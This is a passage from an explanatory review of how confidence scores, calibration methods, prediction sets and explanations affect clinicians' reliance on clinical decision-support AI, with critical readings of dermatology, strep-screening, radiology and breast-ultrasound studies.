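# Calibrated trust in clinical AI: what confidence displays and explanation-quality signals do to clinicians' reliance

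## What is calibrated trust, and how is it measured?

Clinical decision support systems are programs that use patient data to advise clinicians. Many newer ones use a machine learning model, trained on past records or images, to estimate the probability that, for example, a skin lesion is malignant or a patient on a ward will deteriorate. Every model is sometimes wrong, so clinicians have to judge how much weight to give its advice. *Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the tool's reliability for the task and case at hand. To encourage it, developers show additional information with the advice, usually a confidence score, a list of reasons, or both.

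Suppose a ward tool checks every patient's chart once an hour. For a 70-year-old man two days after bowel surgery, it displays a probability of 0.82 that he will need intensive care within 24 hours. It lists three contributing factors: a rising respiratory rate, a falling blood pressure and a high lactate (a blood marker that often rises when tissues run short of oxygen). The nurse thinks he looks fine. She can call the doctor, check him again in an hour or dismiss the alert.

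The 0.82 is the model's predicted probability. A confidence score expresses how sure the model is of the answer it gives, which for a yes/no question is the larger of p and 1 − p. That makes 0.82 for this man, but 0.95 for a patient in the next bed whose probability of deteriorating is only 0.05. (Whether 82 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.82 do deteriorate is a separate matter, the calibration of the model.)

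The three factors come from a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to the prediction. Inputs with positive scores raised the predicted probability, and those with negative scores lowered it. The scores describe how the model calculated its prediction, so a high score for lactate does not mean that lactate is making the man ill. Both the number and the factors are reliance indicators, signals shown beside the advice that should help the nurse judge whether to follow it.

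### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Most of the vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Lee and See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* (2004) and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. In their model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. The nurse may trust the alert but not act on it because three other patients need her, or distrust it but call the doctor anyway because hospital policy requires a call for every score above 0.8. In both cases, predicting her behaviour from a trust questionnaire would give the wrong result.

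People can rely on automation too much or too little. As an example of too much reliance, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. As an example of too little, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Research on AI advice mostly uses narrower terms that apply to single decisions, where over-reliance means following wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

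Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) define it as the match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. But a match on average is of little use at the bedside. If a ward alert tool is right 80% of the time and a nurse trusts it to exactly that degree for every patient, her trust is accurate overall but doesn't help her pick out the alerts to ignore. She lacks what Lee and See call *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. A confidence score or explanation that changes from patient to patient is an attempt to raise both.

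Calibrated trust is hard to measure directly because trust and a system's accuracy are measured on different scales. People answering a typical trust questionnaire rate how far they agree with statements such as "I believe in the system", and no one can say what score corresponds to 80% accuracy. Researchers therefore tend to study behaviour, checking whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, which they call appropriate reliance.

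### Two measures of appropriate reliance

The usual experiment has two steps. The participant answers alone, then sees the advice and may change the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found this two-step design in 20 of them. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for it in 2023, and both look only at cases where advice could make a difference:

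- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)**: of the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, the share in which the user switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)**: of the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice, the share in which the user keeps the right answer.

RAIR and RSR each run from 0 to 1, and ideal reliance scores 1 on both. Both measures are needed to assess reliance, because someone who follows all advice has a RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores all advice has the reverse.

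Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, applied both measures to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 lesion images by placing a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI rating and could move the slider. The researchers made up the AI ratings instead of using a real model. They made 5 of the 24 wrong and told participants that the system was about 80% accurate. They also placed each rating at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, so that how confident it looked was unrelated to whether it was right. A final position counted as correct if it was 61 or more for a malignant lesion or 40 or less for a benign one, and anything in between counted as wrong.

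That gave 5,352 decisions, which fall into eight patterns:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Decisions | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | RAIR, success |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | RAIR, failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | RSR, success |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | RSR, failure |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | neither |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | neither |
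| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | neither |

The dermatologists mostly kept their first answer, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer 139 times out of 1,384, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10.04%. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it 487 times out of 569, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%.

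The counts don't really support reading an RSR of 85.6% as good judgement about bad advice. The dermatologists abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in 14.4% of the instances where they could (82 of 569), and corrected a wrong answer after right advice in 10.0%. If they had been telling good advice from bad, the second figure should be well above the first. The comparison is rough because the five cases with wrong advice were harder: unaided accuracy was 51% on those and 67% on the rest. Still, a high RSR with a low RAIR is the pattern to expect from clinicians who are generally reluctant to change their answers.

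Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, and only because right advice was much more common than wrong advice. Copying the AI every time would have scored 79%. In this experiment, the specialists missed 1,245 corrections by under-relying on the AI and made 82 new errors by over-relying on it, even though the usual worry about clinical AI is that doctors will defer to it. Blind copying would still be a poor policy for a clinic, because a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy count equally in these scores and real tools don't have a guaranteed accuracy of 80%.

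Dermatologists who reported more trust on the questionnaire had higher RAIR and lower RSR, so they were more likely to follow the system's advice whether it was right or wrong. The relationship was weak, since the reported test statistic (F = 13.9 with 222 degrees of freedom) corresponds to trust explaining about 6% of the variance in RAIR. Küper and colleagues give the figure as 24.1%, but 0.241 looks like the correlation before squaring. More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the system slightly less, but were no more accurate than their junior colleagues, with or without it.

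In the nearest comparison, lay people behaved differently. Küper and Krämer (2024), in *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, gave AI advice to 250 people from a general audience who had to sort art images into periods. Compared with them, the dermatologists had a lower RAIR, a higher RSR and a lower average trust score. Küper and colleagues attribute this to expertise and the higher stakes of a medical decision. The two experiments differ in task, stakes and participants, so it is hard to say which of these caused the difference. The difference matters for reading the wider literature because 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers.

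RAIR and RSR have limits too, because they leave out every case where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. Those cases make up 64% of the dermatologists' decisions. They include 543 in which both were wrong and the answer stayed wrong, and such false reassurance could harm patients. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts these cases as over-reliance. By that definition, the dermatologists over-relied in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, or 56%. When only the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice are counted, the rate is 14%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates between studies therefore needs to check which denominator each study uses.

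Both measures also require clinicians to record an answer before they see the AI's output. They can't do this when a ward display shows its number as soon as the chart opens. Committing to an answer first may itself also make people more likely to stick with it.

### Switch rate and weight of advice

Many studies report simpler measures. The switch rate, or switch fraction as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes over to the system's answer. Weight of advice does the same job for answers on a scale:

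weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A dermatologist who starts at 30, sees an AI rating of 80 and moves to 40 has covered 10 of the 50 points, a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, 1 means the user fully adopted it, and a negative value means the user moved away from it. The weight captures small shifts that RAIR misses, such as a move from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion, where 55 still counts as a wrong answer. But it becomes unstable when the first answer is close to the advice, because the denominator is then tiny. Küper and colleagues capped it at −1 and 1.

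Neither formula includes the correct answer, so each measure can rise while decisions get worse. Say a doctor disagrees with a yes/no tool on 20 patients and is right about 12 of them. If she switches to the tool's answer every time, her switch rate is 100%, but she gains 8 correct decisions and loses 12. The dermatologists' data show the same problem. On the five cases with wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 51% to 44% after they saw it, yet each move towards a wrong rating raised their weight of advice.

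Researchers can compute weight of advice separately for right and wrong advice and compare the two. Küper and colleagues did this and found that dermatologists gave right advice more weight. The difference was statistically significant but very small (Cohen's *d* of 0.1), which is hard to reconcile with their description of it as substantial. Both averages rounded to 0.1, meaning that dermatologists moved the slider about a tenth of the way toward the advice, on average, whether it was right or wrong.

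### When stated trust and behaviour part

The trust clinicians report does not necessarily predict how they act. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this with 121 practising US clinicians (48 physicians, 60 physician assistants and 13 nurse practitioners). Each judged eight patients with a sore throat from a short description and a smartphone photograph. For the first four, they used the Modified Centor Score, a familiar checklist that estimates the likelihood of strep from age, fever, cough, swollen neck glands and pus on the tonsils. For the other four, they saw a mock-up AI's "positive" or "negative" result with one of three kinds of support: the system's accuracy figures, a feature attribution drawn as bars for signs such as redness and pus, or similar past images. The AI was always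 right, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

| Support | Stated trust (1–7) | Agreement with the tool | Strep-negative cases judged negative | Strep-negative cases sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor Score | 4.95 | 42% | 75% | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 4.65 | 69% | 77% | 45% |
| AI with feature attribution | 4.62 | 63% | 65% | 51% |
| AI with similar images | 4.82 | 76% | 90% | 40% |

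Clinicians reported trusting the AI less than the Centor Score when the AI showed accuracy figures or a feature attribution. Their trust was also lower when it showed similar images, but that difference was not significant. Yet in all three versions, they agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor Score. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the advice influenced people who consciously felt they did not trust it.

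The jump in agreement is partly an artefact of how agreement was scored. For patients who had strep, the Centor display showed a likelihood of 11–17%, but the researchers counted a diagnosis of "positive" as agreement with it. A clinician who saw 11% and reasonably answered "negative" was recorded as disagreeing. The patients without strep are a fairer test because both tools pointed to "negative" for them. In those cases, agreement with the two less trusted versions of the AI did not differ significantly from agreement with the Centor Score, although it was somewhat lower for feature attribution (p = 0.073). The safer reading is that stated trust fell without a clear fall in agreement.

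Confirmatory testing did follow it, since clinicians sent more of the strep-negative patients for a test with those same two versions. They could accept the AI's answer as a diagnosis and still not want to act on it alone, so a study that records only the diagnosis would miss part of how they relied on the tool. Because the AI made no errors, the experiment cannot show whether they would have caught one.

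### How often studies report over- and under-reliance

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 empirical studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 measured trust explicitly. Of those, 41 used self-report, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI; some used more than one method. Only 6 used a calibration metric, which relates trust or reliance to whether the AI was right. Given this evidence, Strong and colleagues draw no conclusion about how far stated trust differs from actual reliance, or in which direction.

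Ten of the 57 studies described over-reliance or the related problems of automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny) and confirmation bias. The review also describes under-reliance, such as dismissed alerts and reluctance to adopt a tool, but gives no separate count for it. Twenty-eight studies reported increased trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, but if the system never gave wrong advice in a study, it is hard to judge whether the increase was good or bad.

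Ten of the 57 studies reported over-reliance, but that proportion doesn't measure how often clinicians over-rely. Researchers can detect over-reliance only if the AI in their study is sometimes wrong and they check what clinicians did in those cases.

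## What does a model's confidence score tell a clinician?

On a yes/no question, a model's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted risk. A predicted risk of 0.05 is therefore a "no" with 0.95 confidence, and the least confident output is 0.5. A predicted risk close to 0 needs as much checking as one close to 1.

*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) shows that a model's low error probabilities can be misleading. A model called Jev gave each of 19,513 sentences from radiology reports a probability of containing an error. For 12,377 sentences, the probability fell in the lowest tenth of the scale and averaged 0.0037. At that average, about 46 of these sentences would have contained errors, but about 2,070 did, or one in six. A reader who skipped them would have missed almost a quarter of all the errors.

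### Calibration and its error

A calibrated model's probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 turn out positive. To check this, researchers take cases with known outcomes, sort them into bins by score (often ten bins of equal width) and compare the average score in each bin with what happened. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

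ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a skin tool makes 200 diagnoses, 100 with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 75 right at 0.9 and 60 right at 0.6. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. All of this average error of 7.5 percentage points comes from the high-confidence diagnoses, where the tool is wrong 25 times instead of the 10 that a confidence of 0.9 implies.

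A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If 10% of patients on a ward deteriorate, a tool that shows 0.10 for everyone has an ECE of 0 but doesn't help the nurse choose whom to check. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tests open language models on Spain's exam for specialty training, therefore pairs ECE with a measure of ranking, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

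Jev did well on both measures in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which used 172 exam questions in Spanish and English. Its ECE was 0.030 in Spanish and 0.010 in English, with an AUROC above 0.9 in both. About three quarters of its answers passed a threshold of 0.90, and 98.5% of those were right. Microsoft-Decision-1, another model in the test, was overconfident. In Spanish, it gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.950, but only 87.8% were right.

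Jev was close to calibrated on exam questions but poorly calibrated on report sentences, where the lowest bin alone adds 0.10 to the ECE. Calibration depends on the task and population as well as the model, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a vendor's figure for one use will hold for another.

### Correcting the scores

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. They fit a rule that converts raw scores into corrected ones, using labelled cases that the model did not see in training. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends such methods particularly for neural networks, which are often overconfident.

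*Temperature scaling* fits a single number, T:

1. Take the raw outputs, or logits, that the network computes before it produces probabilities. For a yes/no prediction with probability p, the logit is ln(p / (1 − p)).
2. Divide every logit by T and convert the results back into probabilities.
3. Repeat with other values of T and keep the one that makes the known outcomes of the held-out cases most probable.

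With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81, 0.82 becomes 0.68 and 0.5 stays at 0.5. Any T above 1 pulls yes/no predictions towards 0.5, which helps if the model is overconfident in both directions. It can't correct a model that overestimates everyone's risk, because all of that model's scores should move down. Platt scaling, also called logistic calibration, can correct this because it also fits an intercept.

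*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher raw score should never mean a lower risk. It sorts the held-out cases by score, from lowest to highest. Wherever the observed rate drops from one group to the next, it merges the two groups and gives them their shared average, repeating this until no drops remain. Suppose equal-sized groups of patients with raw scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 deteriorate at rates of 40%, 55%, 50% and 75%. The rate drops between 0.7 and 0.8, so those groups merge, and a new patient with either score gets 0.525. This method can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data than methods that fit only one or two numbers, and it can give patients with different raw scores the same estimate.

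Neither logistic nor isotonic correction adds information about the individual patient. When *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* applied both to Jev's scores, the AUROC barely changed. Correction can lower an inflated score of 0.9 to an accurate 0.75, but it can't show which quarter of the answers with that score are wrong.

A corrected confidence score that is accurate at one hospital can be too high at another because the outcome is rarer there. Suppose 20% of patients deteriorate at hospital A, and a corrected score of 0.8 is accurate. That score raises the odds of deterioration from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. At hospital B, only 5% of patients deteriorate, so the odds start at 1:19. If scores are distributed as they were at A, both among patients who deteriorate and among those who don't, the same score raises the odds to 16:19, a risk of 46%. The display at B still shows 0.8, but more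 than half of the patients with that score won't deteriorate. The model ranks patients as well at B as at A, so a hospital that checks only AUROC won't notice the error.

Hospital B could fix that error by adjusting the intercept if it had local outcome data. Differences in how hospitals collect data are harder to fix. If A measures lactate only in patients the staff are already worried about and B measures it in everyone, having a lactate result is a sign of staff concern at A but not at B. Bakumenko and colleagues advise developers to train at one institution and test at another, and to train on older data and test on newer. Local outcomes also become harder to interpret once a tool is in use. If nurses act on alerts and prevent some deteriorations, accurate high scores will look too high.

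### What a calibrated 0.9 can hide

Even when a confidence score is well calibrated for the hospital where it is used, it describes accuracy across a group of cases. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 skin images, of which 900 are sharp and 100 are blurred. It could classify 855 of the sharp images correctly (95%) but only 45 of the blurred ones. Its calibration at 0.9 would be perfect, because 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, yet it would be wrong on 55% of the blurred images. A dermatologist who can see that an image is blurred therefore has good reason to discount the score.

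Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a stricter standard called *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of overlapping groups. They consider it impractical for many problems with more than a few possible diagnoses because it needs so much data. Developers also have to know which groups to check. Age and sex are in the record, but image blur may not be, and nobody may have thought to check calibration among patients for whom the model's explanations are unstable.

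Asking a second model won't necessarily expose a confident error. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Microsoft-Decision-1, Jev and Clef all gave high-confidence wrong answers in Spanish to one negatively worded question about temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head.

### Noisy outcomes and unfamiliar patients

A model can be uncertain because the outcome itself is noisy. Two patients may have identical charts, yet only one deteriorates. Researchers call this *aleatoric uncertainty*, and more training records of the same kind won't remove it, although another test on the patient might. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of similar training data, as when a tool trained on adults receives the chart of a 12-year-old. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty should prompt the clinician to evaluate the patient further, while high epistemic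 uncertainty is a reason for the tool to give no prediction.

The usual confidence score of a neural network does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Most classifiers compute it with *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each class's raw output and divides each result by their sum, so that the scores add up to 1. If the outputs for melanoma, mole and wart are 4, 1 and 0, the softmax score for melanoma is 0.94. The calculation does not use the number of similar images in the training data. It also has no "none of these" option, so a photograph of a tattoo still gets three scores that add up to 1, and one of them may be high.

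After calibration, a softmax score can reflect noisy outcomes reasonably well. But the held-out cases used for calibration normally come from the same source as the training data and include few unfamiliar patients, so calibration doesn't correct the scores for such patients. One alternative is a Bayesian neural network, which uses a range of plausible network weights instead of a single set. Wide disagreement between the resulting predictions points to epistemic uncertainty. Hullman and colleagues note that the computing demands of these networks limit their use on images and text.

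### Prediction sets

A tool can also show several possible diagnoses instead of one diagnosis with a score. A *conformal prediction set* is a list built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The common version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Set aside n labelled cases. For each one, compute a score for how badly the model's output fits the truth, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the correct diagnosis.
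2. Choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, that is the 90th.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a patient with probabilities of 0.55 for melanoma, 0.30 for a mole and 0.15 split between two other conditions, the list contains melanoma and mole. A longer list indicates more uncertainty.

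The set is guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α, even if the model's own probabilities are poorly calibrated. This guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the new patient and the set-aside cases could swap places without changing the statistics. Moving the model from hospital A to hospital B can break that assumption as easily as it can invalidate a recalibration.

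The guarantee is also an average. Sets that contained the right diagnosis for 95% of the sharp images and 45% of the blurred ones would still reach 90% overall. Hullman and colleagues criticise applied papers that call such sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Some versions give a guarantee for each of several chosen groups, but they need more data. A set also doesn't show clinicians which of its diagnoses is more likely, and only user studies can show how well clinicians choose among them.

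### When the probability is all a clinician needs

According to decision theory, a single calibrated probability can be enough to choose an action, because a rational user picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a hospital counts a missed deterioration as nine times as bad as a needless call to the doctor. For a patient with risk p, calling has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 1 and not calling has an expected loss of p × 9, so the nurse should call whenever p is above 0.1. A ward with fewer doctors might set the ratio at 4 to 1, which raises the threshold to 0.2, and could use the same tool unchanged.

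Hullman and colleagues conclude that such a user needs only the *posterior probability*, meaning the probability of the outcome given the available information. Once she has it, no other signal about the outcome, such as a list of reasons or a prediction set, could improve her choice. They find no single best way to use a conformal set to minimise average loss. Conformal sets do suit a user who wants to guard against the worst case, because she can choose the action whose worst outcome across the diagnoses in the set is least harmful.

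The argument assumes that the user weighs the consequences in this way, that the probability is calibrated and that she has no relevant information that the model lacks. On a ward, the last assumption is the hardest to defend. Suppose 1,000 patients have a calibrated risk of 5%, and 50 of them will deteriorate. The nurse notices that some patients look grey and clammy, which the chart doesn't record. These include 40 of the 50 who will deteriorate and 95 of the other 950. Among these 135 patients the risk is about 30%, so she should call the doctor for all of them, although the tool's figure is half the threshold for calling.

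The theory is awkward for designers of clinical tools because it best supports showing the probability alone when the clinician's judgement is least needed. If she has no information beyond the model's, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to produce the best decisions, with a human kept in charge for reasons such as liability. They cite decades of research in which human judgement tended to do worse on average than statistical prediction. If she has extra information, which is the usual reason for involving her, the tool's probability is no longer the right one for her decision.

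One proposed remedy is a combined prediction that is calibrated with respect to both the model's estimate and the clinician's. Developers would then have to collect clinicians' estimates alongside the model's, which ward tools don't normally do.

Miscalibration can cause further losses, depending on the user's threshold for acting on an answer. The skin tool with an ECE of 0.075 gave a score of 0.9 to answers that were correct 75% of the time. A clinic that acts on any answer above 0.5 loses nothing, because 0.75 is also above 0.5. A clinic that requires 0.8 would act on 100 answers that it should have sent for review. ECE puts an upper limit on the loss from trusting the scores, but Hullman and colleagues point out that the limit is loose.

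They also object to judging decisions by accuracy alone, because a good decision can count as an error. For example, a doctor may correctly conclude that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis and follow it up when the patient actually has psoriasis.

### Confidence stated by language models

A chatbot that reads an X-ray may answer "likely pneumonia" or rate its confidence at 8 out of 10. The model generates that rating as text, like the rest of its answer. The rating may not match the probabilities the model computes internally, or how often it gives the same answer when asked again.

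Words are also vague, and doctors' use of them is an imperfect standard. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) uses a survey of radiologists to assign ranges of probability to phrases such as "likely", then measures radiologists' calibration with 2,662 paired chest X-ray and CT reports. The radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "very likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly", according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*.

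Numerical ratings are clearer but can be just as uninformative. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) examined a model that writes reports and gives each sentence a confidence rating of up to 10. Factual precision on an automatic measure was 0.426 for sentences rated 6 or higher and 0.447 for those rated 10, so sentences with the top rating were only slightly more accurate. After reinforcement learning to calibrate the ratings, precision was 0.471 for sentences rated 6 or higher and 0.642 for those rated 10. However, only 53 of the 4,634 sentences were rated 10, and about a third of their content was still wrong by that measure.

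Recalibration also works on stated confidence, but unevenly. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about medical images, Platt scaling cut one small model's error score from 0.257 to 0.150. A larger model's score, from the same family, fell from 0.210 to 0.194, which is less than the variation between runs.

RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, penalizes confident errors. Its first version had 50 difficult cases and counted only correct diagnoses. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 83% accuracy on those cases for expert radiologists, 45% for trainees and 51% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The new version has 200 cases and covers 16 models. Each model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer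 "I don't know". A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number and "I don't know" scores zero. The lab has announced a full paper, and the results so far come from The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on an index that counts confident errors, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly level with the radiologists, but it did not rank first once confident errors were counted.

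However, the index does not measure calibration. If gains and losses match at every confidence level, a model maximises its expected score by claiming full confidence whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right and answering "I don't know" otherwise. Intermediate levels would never be the best choice. A clinician would want a rating of 4 to mean much more than that the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

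Even by that lenient standard, many models answered too often. The Decoder reports that several would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. The problem was most obvious in open-weight models and models trained for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

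## Does showing a confidence score help clinicians rely on AI appropriately?

Researchers have shown clinicians a model's confidence as percentages, short phrases and colour maps. They have mostly measured how much clinicians said they trusted the model, and less often whether clinicians followed its advice or made better decisions because of the score.

### Percentages that clinicians could not interpret

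Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, watched seven primary care clinicians, none of them specialists in balance disorders, use a mock-up of a tool for diagnosing these disorders. Six worked through eight invented patients with problems such as vertigo, tinnitus or falls, and one completed four. They typed in the findings, received a diagnosis with a percentage certainty, and accepted or rejected it while thinking aloud. The researchers had written the diagnoses themselves, giving half a certainty below 30% and half a certainty above 75%. Half of the diagnoses at each level were wrong.

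The clinicians accepted 21 of the 26 suggestions shown with a high confidence percentage and 18 of the 26 shown with a low one. Bussone and colleagues ran no statistical tests on this small sample, and the difference of three acceptances could easily be chance. Three of the seven clinicians accepted every suggestion they saw, so the percentage can't have changed their decisions. Overall, the group accepted 21 of 25 correct suggestions and 18 of 27 wrong ones.

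A suggestion marked 80% was no more likely to be correct than one marked 20%. The clinicians had no way of knowing this, but their comments suggest that they paid little attention to the percentage because it was confusing. Four did not understand it. One asked whether 19% beside Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear, meant a 19% chance that the diagnosis was correct. Another wondered why the certainty was so low if the tool had no other diagnosis to offer. (With ten candidates, 19% could still be the highest, but the display showed only one diagnosis.) Only one participant mentioned the percentage as a reason to trust the tool, and that participant accepted all eight suggestions, including the four wrong ones.

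The study also varied the explanation. Four clinicians saw a full list of the findings that matched the diagnosis, and three saw a short list of only the matching examination results. Clinicians with the full list accepted 11 of 15 wrong suggestions and rejected 1 of 13 right ones. Those with the short list accepted 7 of 12 wrong suggestions and rejected 3 of 12 right ones. Stated trust rose in three of the four clinicians with the full list and one of the three with the short list. Bussone and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, with fuller explanations encouraging over-reliance and shorter ones under-reliance. That is plausible, but one or two clinicians could have produced the whole pattern.

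### High and low probabilities in breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used a real model and a larger group. Their 28 participants, all based in the US, were mostly radiologists, with some oncologists and other professionals involved in breast cancer care. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The model had an overall accuracy of 81%. Participants went through five blocks of ten images, always in this order:

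1. No AI.
2. The AI's diagnosis alone.
3. The diagnosis with a probability for each of the three classes.
4. The same, with the suspected location of the tumour.
5. The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked in that location.

For each image with AI advice, participants rated their trust and agreement on five-point scales. The researchers counted the AI's diagnosis as the participant's if agreement was above the midpoint, and participants gave their own diagnosis if it was below. The researchers called a score high if the model's top probability was at least 90% and low otherwise, then compared the results for high and low scores with those from the block that showed only a diagnosis. The table gives the differences as the paper reports them.

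| Outcome | Diagnosis alone | Change with a low score | Change with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | 3.03 | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Stated agreement | 3.22 | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Time to decide | – | about +50% (p = 0.009) | about −5% (p = 0.818) |
| Accuracy | 73.8% | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |

Low confidence scores were associated with less trust, less agreement and slower decisions, which is roughly what a designer would want. The effects on the ratings were small, about a sixth of a point. With high scores, trust rose by a tenth of a point, which was not statistically significant, although Rezaeian and colleagues call the increase substantial in their abstract.

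Their other main claim is that high scores led to over-reliance, which they infer from a 1.5-point drop in accuracy. They did not report how often participants followed wrong advice with a high score. The accuracy figures also look odd, since an 8.7-point drop is not significant but a 1.5-point drop is. An effect and its p-value imply a standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. The low-score and high-score results imply nearly equal standard errors for trust, agreement and time, but 0.21 and 0.006 for accuracy, which is hard to believe when the same people produced both. If two entries were swapped, the standard errors become about 0.037 and 0.036, in line with the rest.

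So the published table probably has either the two p-values or the two effects swapped. If the p-values are swapped, accuracy fell by 8.7 points on images with low scores, which may have been harder, and high scores made no detectable difference. If the effects are swapped, accuracy fell by 8.7 points on images with high scores, and over-reliance is a much more serious concern than the paper suggests. The overall averages from the same experiment fit the second version slightly better, but not by enough to settle the question, so the 1.5 points is not a reliable measure of over-reliance.

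Another problem with both versions is that the model's output determined which images got a low score. A blurred or ambiguous scan tends to lower a model's confidence, and it may also make a radiologist doubtful regardless of the display. Some of the lost trust on low-score images could therefore be a reaction to the scan. The fixed order also complicates the results, because participants had done 20 images before they saw probabilities.

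*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) almost certainly describes the same experiment. Both papers report the same number of participants, with the same roles and mean age, and the same five conditions. Their starting values for trust and agreement match to three decimal places. The two papers should count as one sample of 28 people.

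The 2024 paper compares whole blocks. Every kind of AI support gave higher accuracy than working alone, but adding class probabilities to the diagnosis made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.543) or accuracy (p = 0.835). If low scores reduce trust and high scores raise it a little, the two effects roughly cancel out, so even a display that worked perfectly could leave average trust unchanged. Better-directed trust should still produce more right answers, but accuracy did not improve in this block.

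After seeing the probabilities, participants also rated the AI as less accurate, by about a third of a point out of five. Participants were about 7 points less accurate with the two displays that included tumour locations than with the diagnosis alone. They reported more stress when locations first appeared, but the probabilities alone had no significant effect on stress.

### Confidence in words in melanoma diagnosis

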